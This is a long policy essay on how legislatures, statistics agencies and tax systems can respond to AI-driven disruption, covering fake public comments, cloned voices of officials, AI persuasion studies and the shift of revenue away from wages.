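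Other bodies now do this work. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that publishes two-page explainers as well as long assessments. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology has worked in a similar way since 1989. Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada, created its own Research Service during the first year of the war by inserting the provision into a bill on another subject. The service's *The Work of Parliament under Martial Law* (2026) shows that it was still operating in June 2026.

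Speed is the smaller problem for legislatures' advisers, because they can write short notes before anyone asks for them. Getting access to companies' evidence is harder, as METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic showed. An office like the former US Office of Technology Assessment would need legal power to obtain that evidence in confidence, and enough support in both parties to survive a change of majority.

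### Standby laws and delegated powers

A standby law is passed in advance and applies only once a stated event occurs. Under a 1970 US law, people who run out of unemployment benefits can receive 13 more weeks of them, without further action by Congress, when unemployment in their state is high enough. The usual test is that at least 5% of insured workers are claiming benefits and that this rate is at least 120% of its average over the previous two years.

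The second half of the test can cut off benefits while unemployment is still high. Suppose the rate rises from 3% to 6% and stays there. After two years the average is also 6%, the test requires 7.2%, and the extra weeks stop although just as many people are out of work. This happened in many states after the 2008 financial crisis, and Congress had to let them compare with an earlier year. A standby law for job losses from AI would need a trigger that stays on through a slow, prolonged crisis, such as a fixed rate with no comparison to earlier years. That would cost more, because benefits would continue until the rate fell.

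Legislators can also delegate decisions to an agency. Chemists who sell illegal drugs can change a molecule slightly to escape a ban on it, so Congress lets the Drug Enforcement Administration quickly ban a new substance for two years if it poses an imminent hazard. In 2018 the agency used this power against a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl. Congress repeatedly extended the temporary ban and voted to make it permanent in 2025, seven years later.

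The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can change that threshold by itself unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months. The threshold is therefore easy to update, but computing power is a crude measure, and developers keep getting more capability from less of it. In the United States, Supreme Court rulings in 2022 and 2024 made judges more sceptical of agencies that rely on vague authority, so a statute has to state clearly what an agency may change.

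### Do reviews happen?

Reviews required by law tend to happen, at least when the law is prominent, but they don't always lead to changes. The EU's data protection regulation required the Commission to report by May 2020 and every four years after that. It published reports in June 2020 and July 2024, but neither led it to propose a substantial rewrite. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016, on surveillance, required the Home Secretary to report after about five and a half years. That report appeared in 2023, an independent review followed, and Parliament amended the act in 2024. The outcomes probably differed because in Britain the intelligence agencies wanted changes and ministers had a bill ready. People harmed by an outdated law rarely have agencies and ministers pushing to change it.

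Sunset clauses go further by making the law expire. In 2008 Congress passed Section 702, which lets the US government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2024 an amendment requiring a warrant to search the data for Americans' communications failed in the House on a 212–212 tie. The leadership probably would not have allowed that vote without a deadline. But members had to choose between renewing the power and losing it, which favours renewal.

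A law can also expire while legislators are fighting about something else. A 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, just before the 43-day shutdown, though hardly anyone in Congress wanted it to. Congress revived it in November as part of the deal to reopen the government. Automatic expiry suits powers that intrude on rights, but compulsory review is safer for protections that people rely on every day. Both work better with staff to do the preparation. In Texas, a permanent commission conducts sunset reviews of about 130 state agencies, usually on a 12-year cycle.

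### Europe's AI Act, revised before it fully applied

The EU's AI Act tested several of these tools. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 with no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, halfway through the negotiations, and legislators had to add a chapter on them. The act came into force in August 2024, with its duties due to start in stages.

The largest group of duties covers "high-risk" systems, including software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare benefit. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European standards bodies missed their deadline for the detailed technical standards companies were meant to follow, and some governments had not yet appointed regulators. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have started. It moved them to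 December 2027, or August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

The delay was defensible, because companies would otherwise have had to guess what compliance meant. But people assessed for benefits by such software will wait another 16 months for the protections, and firms that prepared on time paid for work their rivals could put off. The delay also showed lobbyists that the deadline could be moved.

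The legislature was able to move quickly when it wanted to, amending the act in eight months after taking 39 to pass the original. But none of the act's scheduled reviews prompted the change. Legislators could have foreseen that the standards might be late and tied the start date to their publication, with a final deadline. The Commission proposed something like that in 2025, after the standards were already overdue. A better clause would also have let the simplest duties, such as telling people that an AI system is involved in a decision about them, begin on the original date.

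### AI inside legislatures

AI could help legislators catch up. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to draft and revise laws, and expected this to make the process 70% faster. Drafting takes up a larger share of the time there than in a democracy, because the government doesn't have to win over an opposition in an elected parliament. Faster drafting would not have helped in the email case.

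Software can also slow a legislature down. In 2015 the Italian senator Roberto Calderoli used an algorithm to produce about 82 million amendments to a constitutional reform he opposed. The Senate's president rejected tens of millions of them at once. This kept the reform on schedule, but it let one presiding officer decide which objections counted. A chatbot could write amendments that are much harder to dismiss as duplicates.

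Drafting offices already have a milder version of this problem. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* reports that requests to the US House's drafting lawyers rose by 72% in the first sixty days of the current Congress, and that the lawyers now spend longer repairing AI-written text than they would drafting from scratch. The rise in requests may owe as much to the long agenda of a party that had just won the presidency and the Senate as to AI. The time spent on repairs is more worrying because it means AI moves work from members' staff to the lawyers. The lawyers normally prioritize bills close to a vote, so a backlog would hurt ordinary members before it hurt party leaders.

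Using AI to analyze bills looks more promising. Italy's Chamber of Deputies presented AI tools in 2025 for researching legislation and drafting amendments, and the US House offered Microsoft's Copilot to up to 6,000 staff. A member who gets a long bill an hour before the vote, as many Ukrainian members did in 2022, could ask software which existing laws the bill changes and where it creates new powers. Leaders already know what is in the text, so the tool would help other members more. Someone still has to check the answers against the bill, and an hour is enough to check only a few clauses.

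The number of letters a legislator receives is now a poor measure of how much constituents care, because AI can write convincing ones. In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 30,000 emails to about 7,000 American state legislators, some written by students and others by an early language model. Legislators replied to 17.3% of the human emails and 15.4% of the machine-written ones, so even then offices could barely tell the difference. RadicalxChange, which promotes new methods of public participation, proposes that five to ten congressional offices test software that groups letters by viewpoint and looks for positions supported by people who usually disagree. Ten thousand copies of one message would count as one view. This would weaken mass campaigns, but it would also discard information, because ten thousand people who each took the trouble to write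 deserve more weight than one. An office could record both the range of views and the number of verified constituents behind each.

Lobbyists may gain more from AI than either group. A trade association can use it to track every bill, write an amendment for each committee member and supply the arguments, and its experts can correct the AI's mistakes. A citizens' group with the same software has fewer people to correct them. RadicalxChange notes that a House tool for comparing a bill with current law isn't open to the public, and opening it would be a cheap way to narrow the gap.

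Suppliers have a different advantage, because a company whose model summarises bills for staff may also be lobbying on a bill to regulate AI. Even without tampering, a summary that leaves out one enforcement clause can cause harm. Legislatures can reduce the risk by checking important summaries with a second company's model, keeping nonpartisan lawyers responsible for the official summary, and barring suppliers from reusing confidential drafts.

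Whether these tools, whoever uses them, improve scrutiny depends on the time between the final text and the vote. A US House rule gives members 72 hours to read a bill, but a simple majority can waive it. If AI lets leaders finish a thousand-page text the night before the vote, members will need those 72 hours more than they do now. The House could still act within a day in an emergency that both parties recognised if a waiver required the agreement of two-thirds of members.

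## How can officials know what is happening and what the public wants?

Legislators who have 72 hours to read a bill also need to know whether the problem it addresses is real and whether voters want the bill's solution. They rely on messages from other officials, facts such as the unemployment rate, and signs of public opinion such as polls, letters and consultation responses. AI can help governments process this information faster, but it can also help people fake it.

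### Statistics that arrive late

Official statistics were getting weaker before AI became a concern. In 2013 about 90% of the households chosen for the US government's monthly employment survey answered it, but by 2025 fewer than 70% did. The response rate for Britain's equivalent, the Labour Force Survey, fell to about 17% in 2023, and the statistics office stopped publishing its usual unemployment estimates for several months. A low response rate matters most when the people who don't answer differ from those who do. Someone who has just lost a job and moved in with relatives is hard to reach, so a survey could miss many of the people displaced by AI.

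Money and politics have added to the problem. In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting consumer prices in Buffalo, Lincoln and Provo because it lacked the resources. The 43-day government shutdown then prevented its October interviews, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for October 2025, the first such gap since 1948. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner hours after a weak jobs report that revised earlier figures down. Revisions are routine because many firms answer late, but if a revision can lead to the commissioner's dismissal, the bureau will find it harder to persuade people that its good figures are honest.

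Even a healthy survey would be slow to detect AI's effect on jobs. The US employment survey covers about 60,000 households a month, and the responses include roughly 50,000 employed people, each representing more than 3,000 workers. An occupation with 300,000 workers under 26 would appear in the sample as about 90 people. If a tenth of those workers lost their jobs, the sample would lose nine people, which is about the size of ordinary chance variation. The bureau's detailed occupation figures come from a much larger survey of employers, but each estimate pools three years of answers, which blurs a sudden fall.

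Researchers using different data have therefore reached different conclusions. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from a large payroll company and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work. The Budget Lab at Yale, working mainly from the government's household survey, found no clear disruption that autumn. Both could be right, since a fall confined to young workers in a few occupations would barely affect national totals. The payroll company's clients aren't a random sample of employers, though, and rising interest rates also hurt hiring in technology.

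Tax records are a faster official source. Britain uses the returns employers file when they pay wages to publish an estimate of the number of employees within weeks, but those returns don't give each person's occupation. Adding a job code would let statisticians see which occupations were shrinking while there was still time to retrain people. It would also take employers some time and give the state a more detailed record of every worker, so the law should allow the codes to be used only for statistics.

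Asking employers why they cut jobs works less well. Since March 2025, New York has asked firms that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI or automation played a part, and none did for at least several months. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner have proposed a federal law requiring large companies to report AI-related layoffs every quarter. But firms may hide AI's role to avoid bad publicity or exaggerate it to impress investors. Officials would do better to collect reliable job counts and let researchers work out the cause.

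Incident reports can alert officials to accidents and emerging crises sooner than statistics can. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The rule doesn't cover a benefits office whose software wrongly refuses claims. Aviation has a broader system, in which NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses since 1976. The aviation regulator agrees not to use these reports to punish the people who submit them, which encourages honesty but makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Governments could require reports of serious harm and protect people who voluntarily report near misses.

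AI also helps statisticians directly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses machine learning to classify most of the written descriptions in its survey of workplace injuries, a job its staff used to do by hand. The savings can pay for interviewing if the bureau keeps them.

### Cloned voices

In the summer of 2025, an impostor used AI to pose as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and tried to contact at least three foreign ministers, a senator and a governor by text, voicemail and the messaging app Signal. Lee (2025), in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, reported that the attempts failed and that one official called them "not very sophisticated". Someone had already impersonated Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, apparently after getting the contacts from her personal phone.

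The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) traced similar approaches back to 2023. The impostor typically starts with a subject the target knows well, quickly asks to move to an encrypted app, and later asks for money, documents or an introduction to someone else. In an earlier warning, the FBI noted that many targets were themselves current or former officials.

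Mexican prosecutors describe a more elaborate scheme, though the case has not gone to trial. According to Diario Amanecer's *Caen cinco por presunta red de extorsión que usaba IA* (2026), callers posing as private secretaries first collected personal details. Callers posing as governors and senior officials then asked the victims for money, jobs or contracts. The network allegedly used AI to imitate officials' voices and sent victims invented conversations between those officials as proof. The police arrested five people, including a former treasurer of the state of Michoacán, whose old contacts supplied the phone numbers. The security ministry says the group extorted "substantial amounts of money", according to Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026).

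Trying to detect a cloned voice by ear is the weakest defence against impersonation. The Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre's *Cyber officials warn Canadians of malicious campaign to impersonate high-profile public figures* (2025) suggests listening for a flat tone or choppy sentences, but the FBI warns that a clone can sound almost identical to the real person. Both also recommend confirming the person's identity through another channel, which will still work when clones improve.

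Under a call-back rule, an official who receives an unusual request hangs up and rings the person back on the number listed in the official directory, not one supplied in the request. The check fails if an impostor controls the real phone or account, so a request to move a large sum or hand over authority should also need confirmation from a second person. The FBI suggests that families agree on a secret phrase. An office would do better with a printed list of single-use codes, because anyone who overhears a phrase can repeat it.

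Signed communications are faster once an agency has set them up. Each official holds a secret digital key, usually on a card or phone. Software uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a message was signed with the official's secret key and hasn't been altered since. The signature doesn't prove that the official was acting freely or that an order was lawful. Encryption alone gives much less assurance, because it keeps a conversation private without verifying who is in it. In March 2025, senior US officials discussed an attack on Yemen in an encrypted Signal group to which one of them had accidentally added a journalist.

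Both methods need a fallback in case the network fails. Offices can keep printed directories, a few landlines or radios, and a list of people who may carry an order by hand. Staff need to practise using these, since an office that has never used its radios will probably trust a convincing voice on the phone instead. Checking every message would slow government too much, so the rules should require checks only for orders that move money, release personal records or transfer legal authority. Each check should leave a written record, so staff should not use disappearing messages for it.

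Citizens also need a way to recognise official messages. Taiwan's government agencies send their text messages from one short number, 111, which is easier to remember than a list of warning signs of fake messages.

### Why counting comments was never enough

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked the public about its plan to repeal net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. It received 22 million comments, of which 18 million were fake, according to an inquiry by New York's attorney general reported in Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The inquiry found that an industry group had spent $4.2 million on more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 50 cents each. The group wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, according to internal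 documents described in The Republic's *NY AG*. Contractors copied names and addresses they already held, and one used stolen data that had been posted online, as Fortune (2021) reported. One college student who opposed the repeal apparently submitted about 7.7 million comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

All of that happened before chatbots, which now also let a campaign word every comment differently. In June 2025 an air-quality board in Southern California received over 20,000 emails opposing a plan to phase out gas appliances, and voted 7–5 against the plan. According to a commentary from O'Reilly, an AI-powered platform called CiviClick generated the emails. The commentary also says that when staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, residents said they knew nothing about them. Nobody can show that the emails decided the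 vote, but the result would have been reversed if two members had changed sides.

A surge can also come from real people. After the City of Sydney refused in early 2026 to let a go-kart track stay in a car park, the track's operators appealed to their followers, who used AI to help write 3,682 submissions, almost all in favour. The council's previous record for a planning case was 800. The operators boasted that the 345,000 words would take council staff 45 days to read, RadicalxChange reports. At an ordinary reading speed, one person could read them in about 23 hours, but logging, checking and answering them would take longer, so 45 days might be a fair estimate of the whole job. The council had refused because of the car park's intended purpose, according to Surry Hills News' *Hyper Karting in Moore Park Fights To Stay Open After Planning Knock-Back* (2026), and the amount of public support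 doesn't change that purpose.

Some governments have responded to floods of comments by refusing to treat each one separately. In their research on agentic flooding, Schmitz and colleagues found that German authorities had dismissed comments on environmental assessments in batches. Japanese authorities did the same with comments on the national energy plan, and blocked some submissions by internet address. Dismissing a batch is reasonable if every comment makes the same point and officials have answered that point once. German administrative law already lets agencies deal with one representative when more than 50 people send identical texts. Such a rule is harder to apply when AI rewords the texts so that they are no longer identical, and software that groups them by meaning could include a comment that makes a new point. Blocking an address can shut out everyone in a university or office,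 while a determined campaigner can switch to another address.

The more serious mistake is to treat the number of letters as a vote. Suppose 80,000 of a town's 100,000 adults mildly favour a cycle lane and 20,000 strongly oppose it. If one opponent in 20 writes to the council and one supporter in 1,000 does, the council gets 1,000 letters against and 80 in favour. Then a cycling group offers the lane's supporters a chatbot that writes the letter, and one in 40 uses it. The council now has 2,000 letters in favour, two-thirds of the total, although nobody has changed their mind. A random survey of 1,000 adults would have shown about 80% support both before and after the chatbot, give or take 2.5 points.

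Public consultations are good at finding facts that officials lack but very poor at showing how many people hold a view. Pollsters learned long before AI that even a very large number of responses can misrepresent the public. In 1936 the magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million postal ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would easily beat Franklin Roosevelt, who won 46 of the 48 states. US agencies don't have to follow the majority of comments, but the law requires them to consider what people wrote, because one letter may tell officials something they didn't know, such as that the route of a proposed cycle lane floods every spring.

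### Better ways to listen

Identity verification would have stopped most of the fake comments in 2017. The US House passed a bill in 2024 to require proof that a person had submitted each electronic comment, but it did not become law. Verification could exclude people who lack documents and employees who may need anonymity to criticise a regulated company. It also would not have helped in the Sydney case, where the submitters were apparently real. An agency could accept unverified comments for the facts they contain but leave them out of any published total.

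AI summaries help when there are too many genuine replies to read. Consult, a tool built by the UK government's AI team, finds the main themes in the responses and assigns each response to them. The Scottish government tried it on a consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, which drew more than 2,000 responses. It scored about 0.76 on the government's measure of agreement with human reviewers, where 1 is perfect. It therefore missed or wrongly assigned a fair number of themes, although human analysts also disagree with one another. Such errors hardly change a ranking of common arguments, but they could hide a problem that only one letter mentions, such as flooding. Staff should therefore read every response that fits no theme, plus a random selection of the rest.

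RadicalxChange wants congressional offices to test software that groups viewpoints. To cheat it, a campaign would have to invent many different kinds of people, not many copies of one. A chatbot can do that quite cheaply, so the software depends more on identity checks than its promoters' emphasis on volume suggests.

Officials can use random samples to estimate how many people hold a view, provided the respondents are real people. Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent for online surveys that passed 99.8% of the standard checks for inattentive or automated answers, so online panels that anyone can join are becoming unreliable. Governments can instead draw a sample from an address or population register and invite people by post, which is slower and more expensive.

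A citizens' assembly goes further by giving a random sample time to study the question. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017, and 64% of its members voted to allow it without restriction as to reasons. In the 2018 referendum, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban, though the two percentages aren't directly comparable because the questions were different. Another assembly recommended changes to the constitution's clauses on family and care. The government proposed amendments on both with different wording from the assembly's, and voters heavily rejected them in March 2024. An assembly can show what people think after studying an issue, but the wider public may think differently on polling day.

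Assemblies are also easy to ignore. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention "without filter", but the government weakened or dropped many of them, and in 2021 the convention's members gave its response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Since nobody elected the assembly, a legislature should keep the final decision, but it can commit to debating each proposal and explaining any refusal by a fixed date.

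Speed matters in an upheaval, and Taiwan has shown that a government can consult the public quickly. In March 2024, as fake investment advertisements spread online, the government texted 200,000 randomly chosen people. About 450 of those who volunteered spent a day discussing the problem online in small groups, and AI helped summarise the discussions. More than 85% of participants supported making platforms verify advertisers, and parliament passed a law on online fraud that July. People who volunteer after a text message are probably more interested in the issue than average. A government could save more time by keeping a standing panel, as the German-speaking region of Belgium has done since 2019.

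AI may also help members of an assembly find shared positions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) tested a Google DeepMind system that drafted joint statements from the written opinions of small British groups. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The system did not check facts, so an assembly would still need experts and a human chair.

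| Method | Question it answers | Typical time | Who may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consultation with AI summary | What facts and arguments have we overlooked? | Weeks to months | People who never hear of it |
| Consultation with verified identity | Did real people send these? | Weeks, once the identity system exists | People without documents, and those who need anonymity |
| Random-sample poll | How common is this view now? | Days to weeks | People who never answer surveys |
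| Citizens' assembly | What would people think after studying it? | A day to several months | People who can't spare the time |

### Can AI change what the public wants?

Every method in the table assumes that officials can find out what the public thinks, but AI can also change what the public thinks. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, a larger effect than researchers usually find for campaign advertisements. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points.

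AI seems to persuade people partly through conversation. In British experiments described in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 percentage points (41%) more than reading a message it had written, which implies effects of about ten points and seven points. After a month, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained, or roughly four points. Training and prompting that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

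These participants agreed to talk about politics with a machine, which most people don't ordinarily do. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment published in November, is therefore the most useful study for governments. It tested whether an AI assistant could covertly shift people's views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, over eight weeks. The estimated change in votes was one percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), so the true change may have been zero. In a separate experiment, a single open conversation in which the AI argued against the participant's view moved support by 21 points.

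The gap offers some reassurance against the danger that a company could quietly shift a country's opinion through the assistant people use for recipes and homework. But the evidence covers only one issue and one kind of assistant, and an effect near the top of that interval would decide many close elections. Open persuasion appears to have a larger effect, but part of it fades. If opinion jumps during a chatbot campaign, a legislature should ask the same question again a month later before acting on the result. AI influence alone is not a reason for officials to discount an opinion. People have always changed their minds after hearing a good argument, and a politician who can dismiss unwelcome views as the work of chatbots has an excuse for ignoring voters.

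Petitions are easier to distort than polls. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, compared with a conversation about a non-political topic. The study also compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and then eight persuasion strategies. In both comparisons, the approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Learning new information was associated with changed attitudes but not with signing.

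In Britain, Parliament considers a petition for debate once it has 100,000 signatures. At the rate in that experiment, an organiser could collect them by getting a million people to chat with a persuasive bot, even if few of them came to care more about the cause. A committee could still hold the debate and, before treating the signatures as public demand, pay for a poll of people who had never seen the petition. Parliament could then keep the threshold where it is, since raising it would shut out small groups with a good case.

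## What if tax revenue and economic power move away from the state?

Better information about what people need is of little use to a government that can't afford to act on it. Extra caseworkers, judges and statisticians cost money, and rich democracies raise most of theirs from people's work.

In the 2025 fiscal year, payroll taxes brought in about a third of US federal revenue. Individual income tax brought in about half, and wages make up roughly two-thirds of the income Americans report on their tax returns. Taxes on work therefore supply about two-thirds of federal revenue, while the tax on company profits supplies less than a tenth. Similarly, social security contributions make up nearly 40% of Germany's tax revenue, and personal income tax, most of it withheld from pay, makes up about a quarter. Employers collect and report these taxes, and few workers move abroad to avoid them.

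In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) explains why wages became such a large source of income. In farming societies, land was scarce and most people earned just enough to survive. After the Industrial Revolution, companies could keep adding machines but not workers, so workers became scarce and their pay rose with output. If AI and robots could do everything workers do, companies could add machines instead, and workers would lose the advantage of being scarce.

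The share of income going to American workers is already falling. Pay and benefits fell from 53.0% of gross domestic income (the total that everyone in the economy earns) in 2021 to 50.9% in 2025, according to official figures in FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026). International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports from Commerce Department data that they fell to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. This year is likely to be the first since records began in 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

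AI may explain little of this. Another official measure of labor's share, which covers businesses outside farming, fell to a record low of 52.8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026), so much of the decline came before chatbots. Workers aren't necessarily poorer either, because a smaller share of a larger total can still be more money. Total income grew at an annual rate of 4.4% after inflation in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

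### How much revenue would be lost?

As an illustration, suppose a government taxes income from work at 28% and income from capital, such as profits and rents, at 18%. If workers receive 60% of output and capital the other 40%, labour taxes raise 16.8% of output and capital taxes 7.2%, or 24% in total. If the workers' share falls to 50%, the total falls to 23%. Output would then have to grow by about 4.3% for the government to collect as much money as before.

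| Workers' share of output | Capital income that escapes tax | Revenue, % of output | Growth needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 24.0 | None |
| 50% | None | 23.0 | 4.3% |
| 50% | The ten points that used to be wages | 21.2 | 13.2% |
| 50% | Half of all capital income | 18.5 | 29.7% |

If the government can still tax all capital income, the revenue loss is manageable. Raising either rate by two percentage points would restore revenue to 24% of output. At these rates, the fall in the American share from 53.0% to 49.6% would reduce revenue by about a third of a per cent of output, or $110 billion a year in a $33 trillion economy.

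Growth alone may not be enough, though. The cost of public services rises as the economy grows, because teachers' and nurses' pay tends to rise with pay elsewhere. People who lose their jobs also need support. Programmes funded by a dedicated tax would have trouble first. US Social Security pays pensions mainly from payroll tax and a shrinking reserve. Official projections show the reserve running out in the early 2030s, after which the law would limit payments to incoming revenue, a cut of about a quarter. If wages fell as a share of national income, the reserve would run out sooner.

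Capital income can leave a country in two ways. A company can register its software in a low-tax country and charge its subsidiaries elsewhere for using it, which moves the profit on paper. Income can also leave without any tax avoidance. If a German insurer replaces its claims staff with an American company's AI model, part of what it used to pay in German wages becomes that company's revenue. The second way matters most for countries without a leading AI company, which is nearly all of them.

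### What could governments tax instead?

Raising taxes on work would help for a while. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that labour taxes could ever raise, as a share of output:

*s* ÷ (1 + *e* × *s*)

Here *s* is labour's share of output and *e* measures how strongly people cut their working hours when they keep less of their pay. If *e* is 0.5 and labour's share is 50%, the ceiling is 40% of output, far above what any government collects from work. If labour's share is 10%, the ceiling is 9.5% of output, which would take a tax rate near 95% to collect and still would not fund a modern state.

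Korinek and Lockwood therefore propose moving towards taxes on consumption, such as value-added tax. People pay these whether their money comes from wages, dividends or savings, and a constant rate doesn't penalise saving. They calculate that a 37.5% tax on all consumption would raise as much as every current US tax combined. That would pay only for what government does now, so payments to displaced workers would need a higher rate. They also recommend an equal payment to every resident, which would make the system progressive because people who spend little would get back more than they paid in tax.

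Unlike European countries, the United States has no national VAT and would have to build a system to collect one. A sudden switch to consumption taxes would also hurt retired people, who paid income tax when they earned their savings and would be taxed again when they spent them. A more serious problem is that a founder who spends little and keeps billions in company shares would pay almost nothing and keep the influence those shares give. Consumption taxes could therefore keep the state solvent while doing little about economic power.

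A tax on rents, meaning profits beyond what an investor needs to make a project worthwhile, would reach some of that wealth. If a company would have built a data centre for an 8% return and it earns 30%, the government can tax the extra 22 percentage points without discouraging the investment. But Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that high returns can be a reward for risk. An investor who backs ten risky projects may need one huge success to pay for nine failures. Tax officials would find it hard to tell such rewards from rents.

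Taxes on AI are a popular proposal, but their merits depend heavily on what they cover. A levy on computing hardware makes data centres more expensive, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly avoid it while people remain the main consumers. They prefer to tax AI services that households buy and exempt those that businesses use to produce something else. Robot taxes would also require officials to decide which machines count, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites earlier work that doubted anyone could define or administer them well. Other economists see a case for taxing AI even if it reduces efficiency somewhat, because it would steer companies towards tools that help workers. Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.

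Korinek and Lockwood also describe a more distant future in which AI systems use a growing share of the economy's resources for their own purposes, so output rises without people consuming more. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, usually put at around 4%, because society has to choose between using the gains now and letting them grow. Governments don't need to legislate for this yet, and the tax would work only if they could still collect it from such systems.

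Taxes on capital are easier to avoid than taxes on work, and *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that they would often need international cooperation. Taxing AI based on where it is used, rather than where its servers are, can reduce the problem. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models what happens when companies move AI servers abroad until only 20% remain at home. A levy on the value of AI used in the country still raised about 3.7% of output, while a tax tied to the servers' location would have shrunk. This result follows almost directly from how the model defines the levy, and the model doesn't include foreign governments, which can object. Canada dropped a similar tax on digital services in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. More than 130 countries agreed in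 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American companies from most of it.

### Owning part of the gains

Governments could also own shares in AI companies, usually through a public investment fund. If AI stalls, the fund earns ordinary returns, and if AI takes over much of the economy, its income rises as payroll tax falls. Korinek and Lockwood see this as insurance. They also consider giving shares directly to individuals, an idea called universal basic capital, and voluntary "windfall clauses" under which a company promises to share exceptional profits.

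This insurance is expensive. If a fund earns 3% a year after inflation, it must be worth a third of a year's output to replace revenue worth 1% of output. For the United States, that is about $11 trillion. Norway's fund, one of the world's largest, is worth about $2 trillion and grew out of oil income that the state could save. A government in debt would have to borrow to buy shares, at prices that already reflect investors' hopes for AI. It could instead require companies to hand over some shares as a tax, as some of the proposals reviewed in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* suggest, though the companies would call that expropriation.

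Public ownership also gives a government a financial reason to be lenient with the companies it regulates. A fund that owns a small part of every listed company, with managers whom ministers can't instruct, has less of this conflict than a treasury with a large stake in one AI firm. Windfall clauses avoid the problem but rely on the company's goodwill. OpenAI limited its investors' profits in 2019 and removed the limits when it restructured in 2025.

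Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that governments have responded to earlier economic shifts with new kinds of tax, such as the modern income tax and VAT, but sometimes late. Strengthening consumption taxes and starting a small public fund would be useful even in a slow scenario without mass unemployment, while a tax on AI systems' capital can wait.

### When the money has to go out quickly

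Revenue can fall over years, but sudden job losses can overwhelm a benefits agency within days. In 2020, for example, American unemployment insurance failed many people even though Congress supplied plenty of money.

Each US state runs its own unemployment insurance programme under federal rules. In early March 2020 about 210,000 people a week were making new claims. By the end of the month the figure was above six million, and it stayed there the following week. The previous record was 695,000, in 1982. The federal government funds the running of each state's programme largely according to its workload. Unemployment had just been at its lowest for 50 years, so the offices had few staff when the surge came.

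Federal standards expect states to make at least 87% of first unemployment benefit payments within two or three weeks. By June 2020 states were making little more than half of them on time. Some still used software written in COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and New Jersey's governor publicly asked for volunteers who knew it. Florida's system dated only from 2013, but it crashed so often that the state handed out paper forms.

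The old systems also limited what Congress could do. Legislators considered replacing a set percentage of each person's lost wages, but many states' computers couldn't calculate it quickly. Congress added a flat $600 a week instead, and about three-quarters of eligible workers could receive more than they had earned. The supplement expired at the end of July, when millions were still out of work, because the parties couldn't agree on a replacement.

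Criminals took advantage of the speed. A new programme for self-employed people at first accepted applicants' own statements about their work, and gangs used stolen identities to claim benefits. The Government Accountability Office later estimated fraud across all the pandemic unemployment programmes at $100 billion to $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of what they paid. But stricter checks caused delays. California stopped taking new claims for two weeks in September 2020 while it installed identity verification.

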